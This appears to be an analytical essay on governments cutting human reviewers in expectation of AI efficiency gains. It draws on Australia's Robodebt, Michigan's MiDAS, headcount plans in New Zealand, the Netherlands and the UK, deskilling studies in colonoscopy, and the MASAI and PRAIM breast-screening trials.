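| 14 hours a day, as promised | 68% | 51% |

Even if the tool works as well as the business case predicted, cutting two posts leaves tenants with less protection than before. This error is larger when reviewers were more rushed to begin with, because the same time saving is a larger share of a shorter review.

The calculation assumes that the tool doesn't change the accuracy of the proposals. If the tool also prevented mistakes, the agency could safely cut more, but a pilot that measures only time can't show whether it does. If the two reviewers had saved time by no longer opening page nine, that would have counted as a success.

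### Robodebt and the checks it replaced

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a government budgeting for the results of automation before testing them. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a legal blog post, reproduces the report's overview, which explains what the scheme replaced.

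For years the Department of Human Services had compared the income that welfare recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files where the discrepancy was largest and an overpayment most likely. A compliance officer reviewed each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department did not raise a debt before taking these steps.

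In its May 2015 budget, the government announced welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from applying the same comparison to far more people. The department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years. At 20,000 a year, its officers would have needed more than 43 years to do them, so the projected savings depended on removing officers from most cases.

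Most of Robodebt's savings were to come from recovered debts rather than from salaries, as the housing agency's €120,000 was. Robodebt is therefore only partly an example of saved staff hours being converted into job cuts. But it shows how a saving already deducted from a budget can depend on the absence of human review.

Under the new process, recipients had to go online and explain the discrepancy themselves. If they didn't, the software spread the income their employer had reported evenly over the period of employment and treated the average as their fortnightly earnings. Employers often gave the whole financial year as that period, even for people who had worked only part of it.

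Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. If that was more than a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the software would calculate a debt. An officer who asked the employer for pay records would have seen that the job had ended.

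The department had reason to expect such errors. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports that in a 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, also warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on people's actual earnings each fortnight.

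The work of checking moved to the recipients, who had to document jobs they had held up to five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. The Royal Commission found that keeping contact with staff to a minimum was "vital to the anticipated savings".

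### A pilot that came after the budget

Ministers approved the measure before the department ran its first pilot in May and June 2015. About 60 per cent of the 2,600 people in the pilot did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget estimate had assumed. At that rate, 866,857 reviews would leave about 520,000 people who never explained the discrepancy, and the software would average their income.

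Staff drafted a briefing on the results for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it. The Royal Commission considered two explanations. The department head may have heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or her staff may have been afraid to bring her bad news. Meanwhile, the government extended the scheme to two more financial years in its 2015 mid-year budget update, before the online system had gone live.

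The online system started with a limited release in July 2016. By September, without properly evaluating the pilot, the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers used to check in a year. When the software failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it counted the same earnings twice, as the wage database did with the cleaner's pay. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online process, had debts based on averaged income.

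The government budgeted for the scheme to save A$4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22, including later extensions. The scheme saved an estimated A$406 million, or about 8.5 per cent of that. Setting it up, running it and winding it back cost A$971 million, so the government lost about A$565 million overall. The government also had to repay A$746 million to some 381,000 people, and it wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

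The projections failed partly because the department treated discrepancies as debts. It also overlooked that officers had chosen their 20,000 files for having the largest discrepancies, so the earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the money. The remaining hundreds of thousands of files contained fewer and smaller debts than expected. The department had also assumed that almost everyone could deal with the system online, and it had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to help those who couldn't.

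More officers would not by themselves have made averaging lawful, but officers who obtained pay records would seldom have needed to average anyone's income. In early 2017 the department put a person back into the process by requiring a manual step before it calculated a debt from averaged income. But it continued to accept averaged income as sufficient evidence of a debt until November 2019, and a reviewer who has to accept the wrong kind of evidence offers little protection, however much time they have.

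### An overloaded budget committee

Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, authorised further work on the Robodebt proposal on 20 February 2015. A Cabinet committee that reviews spending approved it only 33 days later, on 25 March. The document that went to the committee did not mention averaging, and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

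According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio alone. In the six to eight weeks before the budget, the committee met constantly, for four to six hours at a time. Its members worked from the finance department's summaries and usually paid little attention to the full proposals attached. They relied on a checklist to know whether a measure needed new legislation.

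The committee had too many proposals to review. Its members could reject a proposal but had little time to read beyond the summary. Their approval, like that of an overloaded reviewer of benefit claims or scans, is weak evidence that anyone had examined the assumptions.

The two inquiries disagree about how far this excuses Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he had earlier seen advice that the law would have to change and did not ask why the final proposal contradicted it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a minister that busy would naturally rely on the finance department's summary, and that he did nothing corrupt. Its argument plausibly describes how ministers work, but it also implies that the last human check on an estimate of more than A$1 billion could not be expected to catch a serious error.

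Both inquiries found that the proposal was rushed. The Royal Commission concluded that the projected savings were a fundamental reason for including it in the budget, although it was at an "embryonic stage" and the people designing it did not think it was ready. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes a senior official who put unreasonable pressure on her staff to deliver the programme on an unrealistic timetable and within the first rough cost estimates. Such early figures are supposed to help ministers decide whether an idea deserves more work, but here staff had to meet them.

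Misconduct contributed as well as haste. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct, one in 2015 by misleading colleagues about the use of averaging, and the other in 2017 by misleading the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. It cleared four other people, including Morrison. A slower budget process might not have exposed a deliberate deception, but it would have given the lawyers and the finance department more chance to find it.

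The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made six recommendations about the budget process. Four would make it harder to hide legal problems from ministers. Under the other two, departments should document the assumptions and data sources behind any expected savings from welfare compliance, and give this documentation to the finance department so that it can test the assumptions. In February 2026 the prime minister's department told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that the government had implemented the first five recommendations, including the one to document assumptions.

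These rules would have helped with Robodebt, because a finance official who saw the assumed response rate could have asked for a pilot before the budget instead of after it. But documentation cannot replace a test, since a department can document an assumption carefully and still be wrong.

### Fraud findings without a reviewer in Michigan

The US state of Michigan combined automation with staff cuts more directly. In October 2013 its unemployment insurance agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which looked for signs of fraud by claimants. Around the same time, the agency reportedly laid off about 400 people, roughly a third of its staff. Claims were also falling as the state recovered from the recession, so automation may not have been the only reason for the layoffs.

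Over nearly two years, MiDAS made about 40,000 findings of fraud without any human involvement. The agency later reviewed them and found that 85 per cent were wrong. It also reviewed about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44 per cent of those were wrong.

Cases that involved staff had a lower error rate, but they may have been different kinds of case from the others, so we can't credit the staff with the whole difference. An error rate of 44 per cent also suggests that many staff did not examine the evidence well enough to find mistakes, or could not act on what they found. The figures don't show whether the layoffs caused this. An agency that kept all its staff but still let the software issue findings that nobody had read would have made the same 40,000 decisions without review.

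### New Zealand's headcount target

New Zealand's government announced on 19 May 2026 that it would cut the core public service to 55,000 full-time posts by mid-2029, 8,700 fewer than in December 2025 (Reuters, 2026). The target does not cover teachers, nurses, doctors or police. The government expected to save NZ$2.4 billion over four years and had already decided how to spend the money. *Public service to be overhauled* (2026), a statement by the National Party, the largest party in the governing coalition, says it will go to health services, education, infrastructure, defence and the police.

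The government argues that the public service had grown too fast. It expanded from about 47,000 people in 2017 to more than 65,000 in 2023, nearly three times as fast as the labour force, and support functions grew faster still. People and businesses still had to deal with fragmented systems and outdated processes. Nicola Willis, then finance minister, said the cuts would come from not replacing people who leave, removing duplication and simplifying back-office work. Merging two departments' payroll teams, for example, could save posts without new software and without affecting anyone's benefit claim.

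The NZ$2.4 billion total covers the whole overhaul, which includes department mergers as well as AI, so AI is not expected to do the work of all 8,700 posts. Still, in *The push for a smaller public service*, the academics Allen, Boston and Macaulay (2026) describe the government as betting that AI can help make up for the lost staff, and say it is far from certain that taxpayers will get better value.

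According to Tilo (2026), in *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts*, which draws on reporting by the newspaper The Post, Cabinet papers also cautioned that AI and other digital tools might take time to make departments more efficient, and that departments under a strict limit on posts could hire more contractors and consultants instead. Contractors do not count towards the 55,000 posts but still have to be paid, so an agency could meet the headcount target without making the expected savings.

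The required cut has also grown. The public service had 63,912 full-time posts at the end of June 2026, so reaching the cap would mean losing 8,912. Agencies would also have to offset roughly 2,400 new posts that other budget decisions create over two years. More than 11,000 existing posts might have to go, or nearly 18 per cent of the June total.

New Zealand, like Australia, budgeted the savings before working out the details. The New Zealand Treasury's *Public Service Transformation* (2026), a release of budget documents, lists a letter to department heads, dated ten days after the announcement, about the next steps for the staff reductions. In October, during an election campaign, the Public Service Commission was still asking those heads for broad scenarios for cutting each department's workforce by 15 per cent. The commission said it was preparing options for the next government and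 not asking for decisions.

By a rough calculation, a one-year delay would reduce the savings by nearly NZ$1 billion. This assumes that all the money comes from the 8,700 posts, and that these disappear at an even rate over three years. On schedule, the government would avoid paying for 21,750 years of work by the end of the fourth year, at about NZ$110,000 each, and save about NZ$2.4 billion. If everything happened a year late, it would avoid paying for only 13,050 and save about NZ$1.4 billion. Faced with that delay, ministers would have to find the difference elsewhere, cut back the new spending, or remove the posts on time whether or not the tools worked.

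New Zealand also has a law on automated decisions in its welfare system, so reviewers of welfare decisions could be affected. Under a single headcount target, cutting a reviewer's post counts the same as cutting any other. If a department leaves posts empty when people resign, it will lose the most staff where turnover is highest, which may not be where the software saves time.

The plan's future is uncertain, and the next government will have to decide whether to keep the target. The governing coalition failed to win a majority in the election on 7 November and needs the support of the small Opportunity Party to stay in power, according to The Irish Times' *Ruling coalition fails to win majority in New Zealand election* (2026). As of 7 December the parties were still negotiating, and the government was continuing as a caretaker. Willis and the public service minister, Paul Goldsmith, are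 leaving office, and the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, has taken over the finance portfolio for now, 1News' *Seymour says Luxon played caretaker reshuffle 'with a really straight bat'* (2026) reports.

### The Dutch and British plans

The Dutch government links its job cuts to AI more directly. In October 2026 it announced 25,000 cuts, which it expects to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035. That is €140,000 a year per post, so the figure presumably covers more than salaries.

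The 2035 date gives Dutch agencies more time to test their tools than New Zealand's agencies, which have until mid-2029. The extra time helps only if the posts stay in the budget until the tests are done. If ministries have to cut by the same amount every year from the start, the first reviewers will leave long before 2035, possibly before the tools meant to replace them exist.

The UK government's *Efficiency delivery plans*, published in June 2025, set out efficiency targets that departments have agreed with the finance ministry, totalling almost £14 billion a year by 2028–29. Digital tools are one source of these gains, alongside better purchasing and use of property. Civil Service World's *SR25* reports that one department's workforce plan includes "greater use of AI and digital tools" and fewer layers of management.

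The £14 billion combines lower costs with improved outcomes. If a tool lets the housing agency's reviewers catch more errors in the same seven hours, the agency has become more efficient but has not freed any money. A finance ministry can count that gain towards an efficiency target without harm, but if it also cuts the agency's budget by the equivalent sum, the reviewers lose the time that produced the improvement.

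Britain also has a more general plan to save 15 per cent of civil service budgets, worth £1.5 billion to £2 billion. Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes it as a conventional attempt to find savings. In *Rachel Reeves's civil service cuts must be a spur for reform*, Thomas approves of the decision not to set a target for the number of posts. Without such a target, a department can at least choose to save on offices or consultants and keep its reviewers.

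| Plan | Posts | Expected saving | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8,700 | NZ$2.4 billion over four years | One of several means |
| Netherlands | 25,000 | €3.5 billion a year from 2035 | Main stated means |
| UK efficiency plans | No overall target | Almost £14 billion a year by 2028–29, including improved outcomes | One of several means |
| UK cut to civil service budgets | No overall target | £1.5–2 billion | Not tied to AI |

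Announced cuts do not always happen. The Institute for Government found that the British civil service kept growing despite ministers' repeated promises to shrink it, including an "immediate" cap on staff numbers in 2023. In the third quarter of 2025, the service gained 3,490 people, about a third of them at the tax authority. The totals in the table are therefore a poor guide to how many reviewers will lose their jobs.

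### The case for taking the money first

The British experience also helps explain why finance ministries don't like to wait for proof. If an agency keeps its full budget until a tool has succeeded, its managers have little reason to make the tool succeed, and any time it saves may go to meetings and other work that nobody asked for. A firm deadline forces managers to reorganise. While the ministry waits, money that could pay for nurses or schools is spent on unnecessary posts.

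The argument for cutting staff when a tool saves time is strongest where staff already have enough time to do the work properly. If a payroll team needs 100 hours a week and a tool saves 20, the team can shrink and still pay employees correctly. But reviewers at an overloaded desk can use the saved time to read files that they now approve unread.

Some tools make review quicker and better, such as the one that helped law students check debt-collection files. But that result does not measure the effect of cutting staff. To show that an organisation had saved money without losing quality, an auditor would have to recheck a sample of decisions from before and after the job cuts, and count the cost of the software, contractors and appeals.

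A finance office can press for savings without guessing how large they will be. It could set a deadline for the housing agency to test its summary tool on ordinary files, including long ones, and have someone recheck a sample of the decisions. It would then cut the agency's budget only by the savings the test supported. If the tool saved the full 14 hours a day with no increase in missed errors, the agency could give up one post and keep its coverage slightly above 58 per cent. If it saved six hours, the agency could give up half a post. The council would have less money for road repairs than the business case projected, but it would know this before it signed the repair contract.

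## Why staffing cuts made for automation are hard to reverse

Suppose the housing agency discovers that its tool saves six hours a day instead of 14. The agency now needs one and a half of its two lost posts back, but the council has already signed a contract to spend the money on road repairs. Although a forecast was enough to justify the cuts, the agency will need evidence that tenants are wrongly losing support to justify rehiring, and it doesn't collect any.

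Even when a government restores the money, it may do so for only a few years. Services Australia, which pays the country's welfare benefits and succeeded the department that ran Robodebt, took on 3,000 extra staff in late 2023. Services Australia's *Budget 2026-27* (2026) describes a further A$1.7 billion over two years, ending in June 2028, to keep about 3,000 additional staff and pay for emergency teams and running costs. Melissa Donnelly, who leads the public service union, argues in CPSU's *Frontline public service boost welcomed* (2026) that the money should be permanent so that agencies can keep experienced people. Even with the new money, the agency's average staffing will fall from 30,888 to 30,212 in 2026–27, according to the Department of Finance's *Services Australia* (2026).

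### Five years to replace forty reviewers

An office with money to hire still has to wait for its recruits to learn the job. Imagine an office that needs 100 reviewers, cuts them to 60 and then changes its mind. A tenth of its trained reviewers leave each year. At the start of each year it hires 20 recruits, who need two years' training before they can review cases alone:

trained reviewers next year = 0.9 × trained reviewers this year + recruits who finish training

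| Years after hiring starts | Trained reviewers | Available for cases if each recruit takes up a fifth of a reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 56 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 2 | 69 | 61 |
| 3 | 82 | 74 |
| 4 | 94 | 86 |
| 5 | 104 | 96 |
| 6 | 114 | 106 |

After one year the office has hired 40 people, as many as it cut, and has 94 on its payroll. Of these, 40 are trainees, and the number who can review cases has dropped to 54. Headcount alone would make the office look nearly recovered, but the number of staff who can review cases doesn't pass 100 until year five.

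The last column allows for the time experienced reviewers spend teaching, which delays the recovery to year six. Services Australia's chief executive, David Hazlehurst, told senators in early 2024 that some of the agency's most experienced staff were training recruits and so were not answering calls or processing claims, according to Brown in *More than 1m claims outstanding at Services Australia*.

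The example also optimistically assumes that every recruit finishes the training. If a tenth of the trainees also leave each year, the office does not pass 100 trained reviewers until year seven, even without counting the time spent teaching. Hiring all 40 replacements at the outset would bring the number of trained reviewers to 89 after two years, but the office would have to find 40 suitable people at once and pay them for two years before they could work alone.

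Cases keep arriving in the meantime. If the office insists on full reviews, it falls behind by the work of 40 reviewers in the first year, 46 in the second and smaller amounts after that. By the time it has enough reviewers for new cases, the backlog would take one person about 140 years to clear. In the sixth year, only four reviewers are free to work on it. Even if the office kept hiring 20 people a year, it would not clear the backlog until the eleventh year. Most managers would cut the minutes per case long before then, which would keep the backlog smaller but cause reviewers to miss more errors.

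### Do people lose skill when a tool does the searching?

The reviewers who stayed may also have become worse at working without the software. That would matter most if the organisation wanted to switch off a faulty tool and go back to human judgement.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The clinics then switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

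Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

The study was not randomized, however, and patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences between the patients could explain some of it. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

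Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study also did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Doctors do much of their searching during the withdrawal. If they had become used to a quicker examination, they may have spent less time searching without losing skill, and a clinic could correct that by asking them to slow down. If they had stopped noticing growths that they used to notice, they would need practice.

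A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least five millimetres.

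| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the rise in how often inexperienced doctors found polyps while they had the AI. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often in the last period than in the first, five found them more often, and two found them about as often.

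Pedersen and colleagues suggest the two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a modest loss, because several inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last period. The doctors had also gained up to two years of practice since the trial began, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

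Other direct evidence is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later did better on measures of quality, but it studied only six doctors. A lasting loss of skill is possible but unproven. An agency that plans to fall back on its reviewers could check whether they have lost skill by testing them on files without the software's proposal.

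### Where future reviewers come from

Cuts to junior posts could reduce the number of experts much later. Gan divides work into execution, producing a first version of something, and evaluation, judging whether it is right. In a benefits office, a junior clerk might enter payslips and calculate payments, while a senior reviewer checks the results. In Gan's model, people learn to evaluate by executing, so entering thousands of payslips would help a clerk notice later, as a reviewer, that 2,300 euros is exactly twice 1,150.

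The number of senior reviewers follows a simple rule:

S next year = (1 − δ) × S this year + μ × N

Here S is the number of senior reviewers, δ is the share who leave each year, N is the number of juniors who started L years earlier, and μ is the share of those juniors who become senior. If software takes over the junior work and the organisation halves its junior hiring, S does not change for L years, because the juniors who become senior in those years have already started.

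Say an agency has 100 senior reviewers, 3.3 per cent of them leave each year, and a junior takes ten years to become senior. The agency halves its junior hiring in 2026. It still has 100 senior reviewers in 2036, so its managers could reasonably think the cut did no harm. The number then starts to fall towards 50, and reaches 75 around 2057.

If the agency notices the first losses in 2036 and immediately restores junior hiring, the new recruits won't become senior until 2046. By then the agency will have about 86 senior reviewers, and at the old hiring rate it would need another 21 years to make up half of the remaining shortfall. It could recruit experienced people from elsewhere, but other agencies might have cut their junior posts at the same time.

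In the second equation of Gan's model, each person's skill also depends on how much execution they have done. An agency could therefore keep the same number of senior reviewers and still get worse reviews, if software had done most of the work they would have learned from. The two effects need separate evidence, because any model in which juniors become seniors predicts a shortage of seniors after hiring falls, but only learning by doing predicts that each senior will also be less skilled.

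Nobody has tested these predictions of delayed effects. In Gan's illustrative scenarios, the number of senior staff starts to fall between 2028 and 2037, depending on how long training takes, but Gan's employment data end in 2025.

Gan looked for early signs that AI was replacing junior work, using US survey data on white-collar workers from 2019 to 2025. If it were, people aged 22 to 30 in jobs with a lot of execution should have become less likely to be employed after 2022, compared with people aged 35 to 64. Gan found no such effect and could rule out a change of about 0.8 percentage points or more. But the sample included only people who were working or looking for work, and it classed unemployed people by their last job, so it would miss a graduate who never got a first job in the field.

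That gap may matter because other studies Gan cites found changes mainly in hiring. Using résumé data on about 65 million US workers, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI fell by about 9 per cent compared with other firms, mainly because hiring slowed. However, Lambert and Schindler found that much of the apparent link between AI and hiring disappears after accounting for remote work, which is common in the same occupations.

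### Processes designed for fewer people

When the housing agency cut two posts, it may also have signed a five-year contract for the summary tool, given up two desks and removed the original documents from the reviewer's screen. Any new reviewers would then have no desks and no way to open the original documents. Undoing each change takes a separate decision, often by people outside the review team.

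There is less evidence on this obstacle, and the clearest Australian example concerns contracts for staff rather than software. The Australian Government plans to move 1,250 frontline roles at Services Australia from outside companies to public servants in 2026–27. It has been reducing its use of outside labour since 2022, so this kind of reversal can take years. But it need not be expensive. The government credits the wider policy, which also covers consultants and contractors, with A$4.7 billion in savings since October 2022.

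Knowledge can also end up recorded only in software. iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules* is about the agency's effort to write down the rules contained in its core computer system. An agency that has not written down its rules will struggle to teach them to recruits after the people who knew them have left.

### Errors that never reach a manager

Managers can see a backlog, but they can't see missed errors unless somebody looks for them. A June 2010 update to Services Australia's software introduced an error that remained unresolved for a decade. iTnews reports that it led to A$19.8 million in overpayments. The agency had no process for calculating age pensions independently. It trained staff to trust the system's figures and gave them little training in working out payments by hand, so few could have spotted the mistake even with enough time.

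The overpayments averaged about A$2 million a year. The age pension paid out A$62.2 billion in 2024–25, according to Accounting Times' *Services Australia blundered $5bn in pension payments in 3 years, audit finds* (2026). An error of that size would have been less than 0.01 per cent of spending and would not have shown up in any budget report.

To justify restoring reviewer posts, an agency has to show how many errors a reviewer with enough time would have caught, and it usually doesn't have that figure. A large estimate of total errors is not necessarily enough. The audit found A$5 billion in incorrect pension payments over three years, but nearly three-quarters of that came from assets that recipients had not declared or had declared wrongly. A reviewer who reads only the file can't detect assets that aren't recorded in it.

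People who receive too much money have little reason to complain, and people who receive too little may not realise it. Services Australia, by contrast, rehired staff after two problems that everyone could see, a backlog of claims and long phone waits.

### How Services Australia rehired

The government presented the new jobs as an answer to Robodebt. When it accepted the Royal Commission's recommendations in November 2023, the responsible minister, Bill Shorten, said the government was putting the "human" back into human services and had created thousands of permanent posts (InDaily Queensland, *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink*, 2023).

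Some of the agency's later recruits made up for recent staff losses that had nothing to do with Robodebt's automation. The agency had temporarily added 2,121 staff during the pandemic, and the 2023 budget let that number fall while telephone waits were getting longer, according to The Canberra Times. The later recruits also processed claims and answered calls, which is different from checking proposed debts. The case is better evidence of how long it takes to rebuild a benefit agency's workforce than of how to reverse a cut made for automation.

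A new government, elected in May 2022, made the hiring possible. It could blame the shortage on its predecessors, and it abolished a cap on public service staffing and committed A$228 million to the new posts. The agency still had over 3,000 fewer staff than a decade earlier, according to the Department of Social Services' *3,000 extra staff to help Services Australia*.

The backlog kept growing at first, from 1.1 million outstanding claims in December 2023 to 1.35 million in February 2024, by which time Services Australia had reached its recruitment target. Hazlehurst had hoped to reduce it to between 400,000 and 500,000 by April. Government News' *Services Australia says outstanding claims reduced by 66 per cent* reported that it had fallen to about 460,000 by 21 July. That was about three months late, but much faster than the recovery in the example of 100 reviewers, probably because recruits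 could learn to process simple claims in months rather than years.

Processing times fell most for the simpler claims, according to the Department of Social Services' *Landmark investment in Services Australia delivers major improvements for all Australians*:

| Type of claim | January to March 2024 | Later in 2024 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid parental leave | 31 days | 3 days | 90% |
| Unemployment benefit | 27 days | 6 days | 78% |
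| Age pension | 84 days | 49 days | 42% |
| Disability pension | 109 days | 71 days | 35% |

Age pension claims can involve complicated assets and income, and the agency said in its 2022–23 assurance statement that staff took time to become proficient at handling these claims. In the first quarter of 2024, just after the recruits arrived, it completed 38.6 per cent of them within its 49-day target, the worst result in the three years the auditors examined.

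The agency later processed complex claims faster. The Australian Labor Party's *Labor delivering faster support for Australian families* gives average processing times of 32 days for the age pension and 34 for the disability pension, and says that the number of staff working on the most complicated matters grew by 37 per cent in a year. The party was in government and had an interest in good results, but its account is consistent with recruits first taking over simple work and staff then training for harder cases. A claim decided in 32 days instead of 74 helps the applicant only if the decision is right. None of these figures measures accuracy, so they don't show how much expertise the agency has regained.

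### Reversals in the Netherlands and in customer service

The Dutch government has also hired again after cutting jobs, according to Marieke Blom of ING. The Straits Times reports that the government's headcount grew by 41 per cent between 2018 and 2025. That growth shows that governments can replace staff in large numbers, but not whether the new people had the skills of those who left or how many of them reviewed decisions.

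The payments company Klarna said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting human agents again. Customers who get a poor answer can complain the same day, so a company learns about bad service much sooner than a benefit agency learns about a wrongly stopped payment.

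In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff's union challenged the decision and said that calls were rising. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had misjudged the need for the jobs, and offered the affected staff the choice of keeping them. It could restore the team without two years of training because it was offering the jobs to the people who already held them.

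The housing agency could keep that option open by lending its two reviewers to another team while it tests the summary tool on ordinary files. If the tool worked poorly, the reviewers could return within days and would still know the work. In the meantime, the city would save no money on the two posts unless the other team had vacancies to fill.

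## Concentrating human time on the cases that need it

Even before the housing agency rebuilds its team, it can change which cases get its reviewers' time. The case of a tenant with three employers needs more time than that of a tenant with one. There is a good argument for giving many cases less human attention, or none, even when saving money isn't a goal.

### The case against reviewing everything

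Delay also causes harm. Some people who appealed to Social Security judges died before they received a decision. If the hypothetical benefits office had insisted on full reviews, new claimants would have waited six months.

When every case gets the same review, reviewers also spend most of their time on cases with nothing to find. European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although only about five or six women in a thousand turn out to have cancer. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to sustain double reading because they have too few experienced breast radiologists.

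Reviewers can also make good proposals worse, and this matters more as the software improves. Suppose reviewers correct 60 per cent of wrong proposals and wrongly change 1 per cent of right ones. If 5 per cent of proposals are wrong, reviewing 1,000 cases removes 30 errors and adds about 10. If only 0.5 per cent are wrong, it removes 3 and still adds about 10. Review could then be worthwhile only if each error it prevented did more than three times as much harm as each error it added.

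In the face-matching experiment, people would have done better if they had accepted every decision the system made. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

### One radiologist or two

Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether radiologists could safely read fewer mammograms (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each woman's scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored below 10, and two read the 7.2 per cent that scored 10. Scans that the software failed to score went to standard double reading.

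Radiologists could see the score from the start, because the researchers hoped that knowing a scan was high-risk would make them less likely to miss a cancer. The software's marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until the radiologist had finished reading the scan. Radiologists could also disagree with the software. The researchers told them to call back women with the very highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and the radiologists called back only 39 per cent of these women.

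| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In the trial, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The 44 per cent is a reduction in readings, not minutes, so the saving in time may have been different.

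Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some are cancers that radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate was 12 per cent lower with AI-supported reading, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse by this measure, but does not show that it prevents interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that the reduction was not statistically significant.

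AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and those women were diagnosed earlier. Some might never have caused harm, and treating those would be a disadvantage of the method. The trial found no increase in the lowest-grade form of early cancer, which is the most likely to be harmless.

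### What radiologists found in "normal" scans

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes Germany's PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, some of them using software that tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. The software also showed a warning if a radiologist cleared a scan it had rated highly suspicious. When at least one radiologist used the software, screening found cancer in 6.7 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did, and a slightly smaller share of women had to come back for more tests.

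PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it for scans tagged as normal, then switched to another program for the rest. The researchers changed their planned analysis to correct for this. Staff of Vara, the company that makes the software, also co-wrote the study.

PRAIM shows what people add when they check easy cases. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal. Radiologists still called back 1,905 women with these scans, and 20 had cancer. That is about 95 callbacks for each cancer found, compared with about six among the other scans.

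Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and 15 per cent fewer women would have been called back. But those 20 women would have been diagnosed later or not at all. The calculation also leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, because PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

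### Why this differs from a budget cut

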